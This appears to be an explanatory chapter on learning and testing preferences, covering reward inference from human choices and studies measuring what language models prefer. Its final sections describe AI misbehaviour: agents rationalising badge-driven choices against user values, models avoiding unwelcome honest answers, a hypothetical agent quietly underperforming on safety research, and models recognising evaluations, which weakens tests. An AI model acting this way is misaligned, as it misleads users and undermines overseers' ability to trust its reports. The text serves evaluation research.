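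But choices between clips of equal length don't determine the advantages exactly, because adding the same constant to every step's advantage changes both clips' totals by the same amount. Suppose a robot has to walk down a corridor to deliver a parcel, and each step has a reward of −1. A step forward has an advantage of 0 and a pause has an advantage of −1. A program could instead learn 1.5 for a step forward and 0.5 for a pause, which fit the choices equally well. If the task ends on delivery and there is no discounting, the robot can then collect 0.5 per step forever by pausing, so it never delivers the parcel.

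Numbers that are too low have the opposite effect and make the agent hurry to end the task. This is harmless for a delivery but harmful for a job that should continue. An agent that takes the action with the highest number in each situation avoids both problems.

Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using learned advantages in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They predicted that the result would depend on whether the agent could gain by going round a loop. If it could, adding up the advantages would do worse in tasks the agent should finish and better in tasks it should continue. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. Extending the clips with zero-reward steps after the end of the task brought the highest learned advantages closer to 0 but did not remove the problem.

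This problem mostly doesn't affect language models, because their developers usually treat each reply as a complete task. Training therefore looks for the highest-scoring reply and doesn't add scores across a conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that the same procedure makes sense if the scores are advantages, which may explain why it works well despite a poor model of how people choose.

### Lingering at a means

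A person may prefer a clip because of where it ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines people who judge a clip by its rewards plus the long-run value of its last situation. A program that learns from these judgments as if only the rewards counted can treat that value as a reward for the situation itself. The paper proves that, when each comparison is between two steps from the same situation, the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant.

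One of its illustrations is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion briefly, then for longer, until they recover. We can put numbers on a simplified version. While the therapist waits, there is a 1% chance at each step that a patient arrives. An exercise has a utility of −1 because it is unpleasant. The therapist can then repeat the exercise or move on to the cure, which has a utility of 20, and go back to waiting.

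The best policy does one exercise, cures the patient and waits. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.186 per step. Having a patient in an exercise saves an average wait of 100 steps, so its value is 18.6 more than the value of waiting. A program that confuses value with reward learns the last column:

| Situation | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
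| Exercise | −1 | 18.6 |
| Cure | 20 | 19.8 |

Under the learned reward, repeating the exercise earns 18.6 per step, while curing patients earns only 0.38 because most of the time is spent waiting. The therapist therefore repeats the exercise forever, which earns −1 per step under the true reward. A much smaller error would have the same effect. If the other two rewards were correct, any learned reward above 0.2 for the exercise would be enough.

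Using the advantage would have prevented this, because repeating the exercise has an advantage of −1.19. If clips start in the same situation and involve no chance, people who judge by regret make the same choices as people who add the value of the last situation. The outcome depends on whether the program credits the preference to the step or to the situation it leads to.

Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* recounts an experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Van Roy describes how to remedy this by including the value of the last situation in the choice model and learning rewards and values separately. But the therapist example shows that a program may have to separate them very accurately.

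### Preferences and mistakes

All these models assume that people usually choose what is better for them. Suppose an owner never replaces worn machines. Replacing one may cost the owner 1.2, which makes never replacing the best policy. Or it may cost 0.5, and the owner considers only the current period, in which keeping a worn machine earns 0.2. If an agent assumes the first explanation when the second is true, it leaves the owner 2.31 worse off, starting from a worn machine.

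An experiment can separate these two explanations, because a subsidy of 0.1 per replacement is enough to persuade the far-sighted owner, while the short-sighted one needs more than 0.7. However, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that experiments can't separate every pair of explanations.

They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which is a rule for turning a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and bias. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. The following explanations fit an owner whatever the owner does:

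- The owner wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- The owner wants each action for its own sake, with a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else.
- The owner wants the opposite of what we think and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

The last explanation puts a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner. The two cancel, so it makes the same predictions as the explanation without them in every environment, with or without a subsidy. Asking the owner doesn't help, because the answers are also behaviour, and both explanations predict the same answers.

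Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work here either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In any reasonable programming language, two minus signs add almost nothing to that length. The other two explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce anyway.

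A realistic explanation probably needs more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people want has to specify the size of this bias and of many others. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with examples, but they state it as a conjecture, not a theorem.

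If every reward remains possible, the agent can't protect the user by acting cautiously, because every policy has at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how their actions fall short of it, which observation alone can't supply. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

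Critics have objected that the same argument would apply to physics, where strange combinations of laws and starting conditions can also reproduce everything we observe, yet physicists still find useful laws. But physicists can tolerate some ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, and either will do for predicting. An agent, however, has to act on the preferences it infers, and a reward and its negative require opposite actions.

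*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and thinking power, which is a stronger assumption than simplicity. It explains many habits as ways to avoid laborious planning, and it gives more weight to decisions made after careful thought. It also makes the perverse owner unlikely, because working out the worst action takes effort that a sensible person wouldn't make. The proposal answers the pessimism about inference more than it answers the theorem, because it supplies the kind of assumption that the theorem shows is needed.

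A tester can state what they assume about the user's utility and check whether the result depends on it. If an agent passes when the tester assumes a far-sighted user but fails when the tester assumes a short-sighted one, the tester needs to learn more about the user before trusting the result.

### The user's beliefs or the agent's

Even if the tester knows the user's utility exactly, they still have to decide whose beliefs to combine it with. Suppose an agent has worked out tomorrow's winning lottery number and can spend $100 of the user's money on a ticket that will pay $1,000. The user thinks any ticket has a one in 10,000 chance of winning, so they would expect to lose $99.90 and wouldn't buy it. The agent knows that buying it would gain the user $900. If the agent buys the ticket, it fails a test that compares its action with the user's own choice but passes a test that measures how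 much utility the user gets.

The case for using the agent's knowledge is that the user wants the money. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from knowing or calculating things that its user can't. If the agent had time to explain how it found the number, the user would presumably agree to the purchase.

A rival proposal, policy alignment, tells the agent to take the action with the highest expected utility according to the user's beliefs. This can still allow buying the ticket, because the user also has beliefs about the agent. Users will approve of a policy of buying in such cases if they think an agent this sure of a number is right more than one time in ten, but not if they think it is usually deluded about lotteries. Defenders of policy alignment say the agent shouldn't buy without the user's approval, even if it happens to be right, because people have no reason to want an agent that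 acts on beliefs they have good grounds to distrust.

Those who think an agent should maximise the user's utility reply that this objection is about bad beliefs, since an agent that is often wrong about lotteries also fails to maximise that utility. That is true, but an agent can only maximise expected utility by its own probabilities, and it may not know when those are wrong. The two views differ most when an agent is confident that a plan will be very good for people, those people are confident that it will be very bad, and there is no time to find out who is right. In that case, an agent that relies on its own beliefs goes ahead, while a policy-aligned agent doesn't.

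Policy alignment also requires less information about the user. Suppose a homeowner turns down flood insurance at $300 a year. They may think there is a 1% chance of a flood that would be as bad for them as losing $10,000, or a 2% chance of one as bad as losing $5,000. The expected loss is $100 in both cases, so the refusal doesn't show which is true. A policy-aligned agent doesn't need to know, because it declines the insurance either way. If an agent instead uses its own estimate of a 5% chance, the expected loss is $500 in the first case and $250 in the second, so whether the insurance is worth buying depends on which case is true. Questions about lotteries with agreed odds, like the one about the holiday, can help to tell the two cases apart.

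But the homeowner may be wrong about floods. If the chance of a flood is 5% and a flood is as bad as losing $10,000, declining the insurance costs them $200 a year on average, and the policy-aligned agent has gone along with the error. People may also approve of methods they wrongly trust, or be unable to understand the evidence an agent uses. And a policy-aligned agent still needs its own beliefs to work out what the user believes, though it can then go wrong only by misjudging the user.

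*Goal Alignment* falls between the two. A user asks a robot for tea and explains how to make it: fetch the ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves and brew them. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot uses the user's beliefs to work out the outcome they expected, which is tea made from good leaves and a ladder beside the cupboard. It asks the user which of these features matter, then uses its own knowledge to find another way to achieve the ones that do. It doesn't ask whether tea is all the user wants, because people leave out what they take for granted, such as using water.

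This works when the user's beliefs are wrong about the means, but it doesn't settle a disagreement about whether a plan will turn out well. To settle that, the user has to decide how far to trust the agent's beliefs in each context, as in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. If a user lets the agent choose investments but not medical treatment, the tester should use the agent's beliefs about investments and the user's beliefs about medical treatment.

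### Risk and incomparable options

A dislike of risk is not in itself a problem for these methods. A user who prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 may have a utility equal to the square root of the money. The sure option has a utility of about 6.3, and the gamble has an expected utility of 5. An agent whose reward is the number of dollars would take the gamble, which this user values the same as a sure $25.

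Other attitudes to risk don't fit any utility function. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example. People first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

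Let the utility of getting nothing be 0, and let u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. The first choice means that u₁ is greater than 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, so 0.11u₁ is greater than 0.10u₅. The second choice means that 0.11u₁ is less than 0.10u₅, so no values of u₁ and u₅ are consistent with both choices.

A tester could treat one of the choices as a mistake, but it isn't obvious which, or whether either is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to this problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the user stands by both choices, an agent that maximises an expected sum of rewards can't match them. The tester can still compare the agent's actions with the user's choices one by one, but can't use a reward function to do it.

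People may also be unable to rank two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person might prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. A small improvement to one option can show whether they are equal or the person can't compare them. An extra $100 a year in one country would decide the matter if the options were exactly equal, but probably wouldn't if the person can't compare them.

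No single number for each option can represent such a gap, because if two options had equal numbers, adding the $100 to one would settle the choice. According to a traditional argument, rational people can't have such gaps, because others could exploit anyone who did. Suppose A⁺ is slightly better than A, and someone can't compare B with either. They might swap A⁺ for B, then B for A, and end up with a worse option than they started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, answer that people can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up.

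The participants in the delivery game could answer "same" or "can't tell", and Knox and colleagues left out the "can't tell" answers. A tester who uses tau-b should also leave them out, because a user who can't tell hasn't said that the options are tied. Another approach is to give each option a range of utilities and count a choice as wrong only if its whole range lies below that of another available option.

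### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that agents shouldn't aim to match a user's preferences, however well anyone can measure the match. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, and those preferences change over time and across contexts. An agent can also know what someone prefers without knowing why. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of a person who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook more vegetables, but if she wants to be healthy, it could look for healthier ice cream.

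The paper proposes that an agent should meet the standards of its role. A general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and the people it affects should agree on what that ideal requires. The paper accepts learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another. That would cover setting a car's following distance and probably landing a simulated spacecraft, but not an assistant that helps with someone's career, money and family. The paper doesn't claim to settle any of these questions.

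One reply is that a utility function can include the reasons, with helpfulness, honesty and health as separate features. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that an agent can't simply read such concepts off a situation. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, the agent has to work out what the other person is trying to do. They add that a weighted sum assumes people can always trade one value against another. The first answer shows that the features are hard to compute, which doesn't rule out a utility function. The second is a stronger objection because it returns to the gaps that no single number can represent.

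A standard for a role must also favour some actions over others before an agent can follow it. A tester could compare the agent's ranking with the standard's instead of the user's, and most of the same tests would apply. The people who wrote the standard would then have to answer the tester's questions, and they too might disagree or change their minds.

The proposal matters most when the standard conflicts with what the user wants. If a user asks for help with a fraud, a good assistant refuses, and a test against the user's preferences would count this as a failure. But if a user has unusual and harmless wishes, an agent may meet every agreed standard and still rank that user's options in the wrong order.

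## Measuring what language-model agents prefer

An agent built on a large language model has no list of rewards or feature weights for a tester to read. Its developers trained it with rewards, but the trained model may rank actions differently than those rewards would. The tester therefore has to estimate the agent's utilities from its choices, much as a program estimates a user's.

### From forced choices to utilities

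Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 language models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and ask which one the model would prefer. The model may answer only with a letter.
2. Ask the question ten times, then swap the two outcomes and ask ten more times. The share of all the answers that favour an outcome is the model's probability of preferring it.
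3. Give every outcome a utility, choosing the numbers so that they reproduce these probabilities as closely as possible.
4. Use the utilities to predict the model's choices between pairs that played no part in the fit.

The third step uses a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one question to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

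Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the booking agent from the holiday example is a language model. It picks Cardiff over Bangkok 90% of the time when Cardiff is listed first and 50% of the time when Cardiff is listed second, which averages 70%. It picks Bangkok over Amsterdam 85% of the time. If every variance is one half, the square root of the sum of two variances is 1, so Cardiff's mean utility is 0.52 above Bangkok's and Bangkok's is 1.04 above Amsterdam's. The agent should then pick Cardiff over Amsterdam 94% of the time, and the tester can check this prediction because the fit didn't use that pair. On a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is at 0.66, fairly close to the traveller's 0.75.

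500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them in this way would take about 2.5 million questions. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random selection of pairs. Their program then looks for pairs of outcomes that have similar estimated utilities and have appeared in few questions so far.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Random answers would make a quarter of all triples circular, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case.

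These checks show that a single ranking explains most of a model's answers. They are weaker evidence for the sizes of the gaps in utility, which are estimated from how inconsistently the model answers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked about lotteries, and compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer for more capable models. The holiday lottery gives a similar check on the booking agent, which should give up a certain trip to Bangkok for the lottery once the chance of Cardiff passes 66%.

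The paper's best-known result, a set of exchange rates between human lives, depends heavily on the sizes of the gaps. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives in a country with the curve a ln N + b. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the curves implied that saving about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as saving one in Japan. If a is 1 for both countries, a ratio of ten corresponds to a difference of 2.3 in b. Most utilities lie between −3 and 3, and an error of 0.7 in that difference would change the ratio to five or twenty, so the direction of such a bias is easier to establish than its size.

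The same questions can measure agreement with a chosen person or group. Mazeika and colleagues used another language model to simulate citizens with profiles from US census data, and took a majority vote of six of them on each question. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, agreed with the vote on 73.2% of test questions before training on the simulated citizens' preferences and 90.6% afterward.

This kind of agreement doesn't guarantee matching behaviour outside the A-or-B format. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the retrained model named its own highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before retraining. The largest models in the study did so more than 60% of the time.

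### Whether the preferences survive a change of format

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked language models survey questions about values and changed only the presentation, for example by listing the answers in ascending or descending order. Every model's answers changed significantly, often by more than one standard deviation of human answers. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose between numbers, names and cities, and found that some wordings brought out a preference that others suppressed, with differences that chance alone could not explain.

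Mazeika and colleagues had checked for this problem. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced the option labels A and B with others, and placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

Both findings can be true because the 500 outcomes differ widely in utility and include both a $10 gift and an asteroid devastating the Earth. A new format that preserves the order of such extremes will produce a high correlation even if it reorders outcomes with similar utilities. A tester who wants to know how an agent ranks two similar flights should therefore try different formats on those flights.

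The order of the options affects the answers especially strongly. When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to answer A regardless of which outcome is listed as A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, tends to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. Averaging over both orders converts such answers to a 50% preference, and they found that utilities fitted to the averages predicted held-out choices better.

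That is a good reason to average when estimating utilities, but an agent at work usually sees its options once, in one order. If it always takes the first of two flights that it values almost equally, an airline can get the booking by paying for the top position. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found large position biases in several of the 20 models they tested. They count circular preferences as incoherent even when position bias causes them. More capable models tended to have fewer circular preferences, but when they left out the most biased models, this tendency became somewhat weaker for choices between questions and was not significant for choices between work tasks.

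Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes themselves. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A ladder about treating a sick child, for instance, could run from brief relief to a full cure. A model that prefers the treatment to some unrelated outcome should prefer a better version of the treatment at least as often. After removing ladders with an unclear order, Ajayi and colleagues compared each of 100 ladders with 30 unrelated statements, which gave 3,000 sequences of seven win rates per model. The table shows how many sequences never fell from one version to the next:

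| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason before it answered helped at every size, and the largest model was not the most coherent. The test is strict, because a sequence fails if the win rate dips even slightly at any of its six steps. If the steps were independent, the best score in the table would mean a 5% chance of a dip at each step, and the worst score would mean about 20%. Seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 sequences, so the models clearly follow the ladders, but a tester can't rely on them to get every small improvement right.

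Another reply to the criticism is to accept that preferences change with the prompt and look for something inside the model that changes with them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes simple predictors trained on the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The predictors revealed a pattern that tracked the models' choices between tasks across a range of prompts and situations. Changing the prompt may therefore change what the model prefers, as well as add noise to the measurement.

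This makes the measurements more meaningful but doesn't give the tester a single ranking for each model, because models can adopt personas with radically different preferences. A tester should estimate an agent's utilities under the instructions it will have at work, since a ranking obtained without them may belong to a different persona.

### What models report and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they give when asked general questions with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that a decision about an imaginary runaway trolley is still a stated preference, because it has no consequences for the model or anyone else. Studies of the gap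 between stated and revealed preferences differ in how closely their scenarios resemble real decisions and in what answers they allow.

The second difference can determine the result. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them directly. They derived a second ranking from the models' decisions in 3,000 dilemmas and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely the positions match. When the models had to choose every time, the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" in the direct comparisons, it rose to about 0.7, because weak preferences dropped out. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

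Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings. This avoids treating "can't tell" as a tie, but it may leave few comparisons to rank the values by. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model gives neutral answers for 95% of them, only six remain. A correlation near zero then doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values, so a report of the gap between stated values and actions should include the share of neutral answers.

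*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower kind of preference, how much weight a model gives to different medical errors. The model sees a patient's details and can diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Suppose the loss is 10 for missing an illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. If the chance of illness is 20%, the expected loss is 0.8 for a diagnosis and 2 for ruling the illness out, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected loss for a diagnosis falls to 0.4, making it the best choice.

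As with the homeowner who turned down flood insurance, a decision reveals the costs behind it only if the tester also knows the probability. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model for the probability in a separate conversation, then found the costs that best explained its decisions. They also asked the model to report its costs directly. The table gives the share of decisions that each set of costs predicts, across four medical problems:

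| Model | Reported costs | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to explain the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which a low cost of deferring easily explains. Even so, a tester who relied on the first column would be wrong about many decisions, including about three quarters of those made by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Brown and colleagues' one-question test, which asks an agent for its weights, would be unreliable here even if the agent wasn't trying to cheat.

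For a user, it matters more whether a model adopts the costs it is given. When Yamin and colleagues specified costs in the prompt, the costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards them, but often fell short or overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Similarly, when Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of the 16 values as an instruction, its decisions didn't reliably move closer to that ranking, and Claude models' decisions consistently matched it less well.

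Prompts can also change more than the tester intends. When Yamin and colleagues told the models the true probability of illness, the models deferred less often, as if they had become more averse to deferring. A tester who expected only the models' beliefs to change would have predicted the effect badly.

Games provide decisions with definite payoffs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts what a model does in the final round of a game from preferences fitted to its answers. Because no rounds follow, a move's long-run value is its immediate reward, so the prediction needs no assumptions about planning. The predictions covered the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment. The most consistent mismatch between predicted and actual behavior was in the model's own payoff,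 while the others depended on the game and the model.

### Choices with work attached

Wang and colleagues had their 20 models carry out the options they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative tasks of similar length, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

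In another experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. The estimated effect was −310 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means the models would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. This preference could hurt a user who asks an agent to review a business plan and needs to hear about its flaws. Wang and colleagues caution that models labelled the questions and disagreed moderately about the labels.

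An agent that prefers an outcome when asked may still do nothing to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that its work was an entry in a competition and that, if it won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version of the prompt the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models then judged which piece of work was better, without seeing the prompts. Further comparisons used the same tasks with different changes to the prompt:

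| First prompt | Second prompt | First one's work judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result did not differ detectably from chance across 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties. The second rules out two explanations: that the models were already doing their best, and that the judges couldn't tell the difference. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did not simply ignore what it would fund, since the harmful outcomes affected their work. Rankings from forced choices predicted further forced choices very accurately but did not predict effort at all.

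Other kinds of behaviour may follow preferences more closely. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined several. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Forced choices may predict advice and refusals better because both resemble choices between options.

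Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, come closest to studying a user delegating a task. They built copies of shopping, travel, dining and housing websites and gave four web-browsing agents 14 tasks. Some instructions included one of 12 values or preferences, such as choosing vegan food, and others included none. Agents given a value or preference used more of the relevant filters and generally reached results that fitted it. Without one, they took the shortest route and tended to favour low prices and popular choices.

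In six of the tasks, the copied websites also contained discount labels and best-seller badges. These often led the agents to choose against the user's values, and the agents then gave reasons that made the choice sound consistent with those values. A tester who read only the explanations would have missed the problem. A test on a plain list of products would also miss it, because the list would lack the labels and badges that influence the agent without changing what the user wants.

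### How well reward-model accuracy predicts behaviour

A reward model gives a number for any answer, unlike the language model it helps to train, so developers can test it directly. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used set of trios, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model's accuracy is the share of trios in which it scores the better answer higher. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the test covers only comparisons within a situation.

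*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher accuracy on RewardBench tended to produce worse language models when used for training. This might have happened because the top reward models already got most of the benchmark's comparisons right, so the remaining differences in score were a poor measure of their general quality.

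*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that uses new prompts written by people, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from other tests. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench*, and their scores correlated highly with performance in later use.

Some of the 20 points probably come from the format. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the 1,865 cases, which cover areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Outside one subset that deals with ties, each case has one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model must rank the good one first. Guessing therefore scores 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that gets 90% of single comparisons right would get three independent ones all right only 73% of the time. The three comparisons share the same good answer, so they aren't fully independent and the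 drop from the format should be smaller, but scores from the two tests still can't be compared directly.

A high correlation across many reward models helps a developer choose one. It is weaker evidence about the resulting language model, because training can favour answers unlike any in the benchmark. An accurate reward model also doesn't show that the trained agent has adopted its ranking. The developer still has to test the agent, whose behaviour may depend on how it interprets the test.

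### The situation as the agent sees it

Two tasks that look identical to a tester may be different situations for the agent. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models did the same writing tasks less well when the outcome was harmful than when it wasn't. A tester can use the same method on other kinds of work. Suppose a developer gives an agent matched coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. The agent completes 80% of the graded items when the prompt presents the work as research to make AI more capable, and 50% when it is presented as safety research.

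Since the tasks match, their difficulty can't explain the gap. The safety framing might make the work harder for any model, for instance by adding distracting text. The developer can check this by giving both versions to a second model. If the second model shows no gap, the first is probably responding to the purpose of the work. But the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the model dislikes safety research or objects to particular tasks within it, such as teaching models to evade monitoring.

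If the agent in this example accepts every task but does some badly without saying so, a tester who records only which tasks it accepts will find no preference between the two framings. The agent can do a task well, do it badly or refuse it, so the tester also has to measure the quality of the work. A tester who saw only the 50% might also conclude that the agent lacked the skill.

An agent's choices may depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did. GPT-6 Astra may consider this even more often than it mentions it, because it writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this awareness weakened Apollo's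 tests.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and neither proves that it behaves differently as a result. But if a model almost always considers this possibility, the tester has few other cases for comparison. Suppose it does so in 950 of 1,000 cases. If it had a 1% chance of acting against its user in each of the other 50, the tester would have about a 60% chance of seeing no example among them. Good behaviour in the 950 cases could reflect how the model ranks actions ordinarily or how it ranks them when it thinks it might be tested.

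Wang and colleagues think the problem is less serious for their experiments, because the models had to do the work they chose and it was far from obvious which choice would look good to an examiner. That is a reasonable defence for a choice between writing ten metaphors and writing twenty. It doesn't help in checking whether an agent serves its user, because the answer that looks good there is usually obvious.

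Matched comparisons are somewhat more robust to a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the model suspects a test equally in both versions of a task, a difference in its behavior between them still shows that the framing affects what it does. The comparison is harder to interpret if one version looks more like a test, as a task presented as safety research might. A tester can check for this by counting how often the model mentions a possible evaluation in each version.
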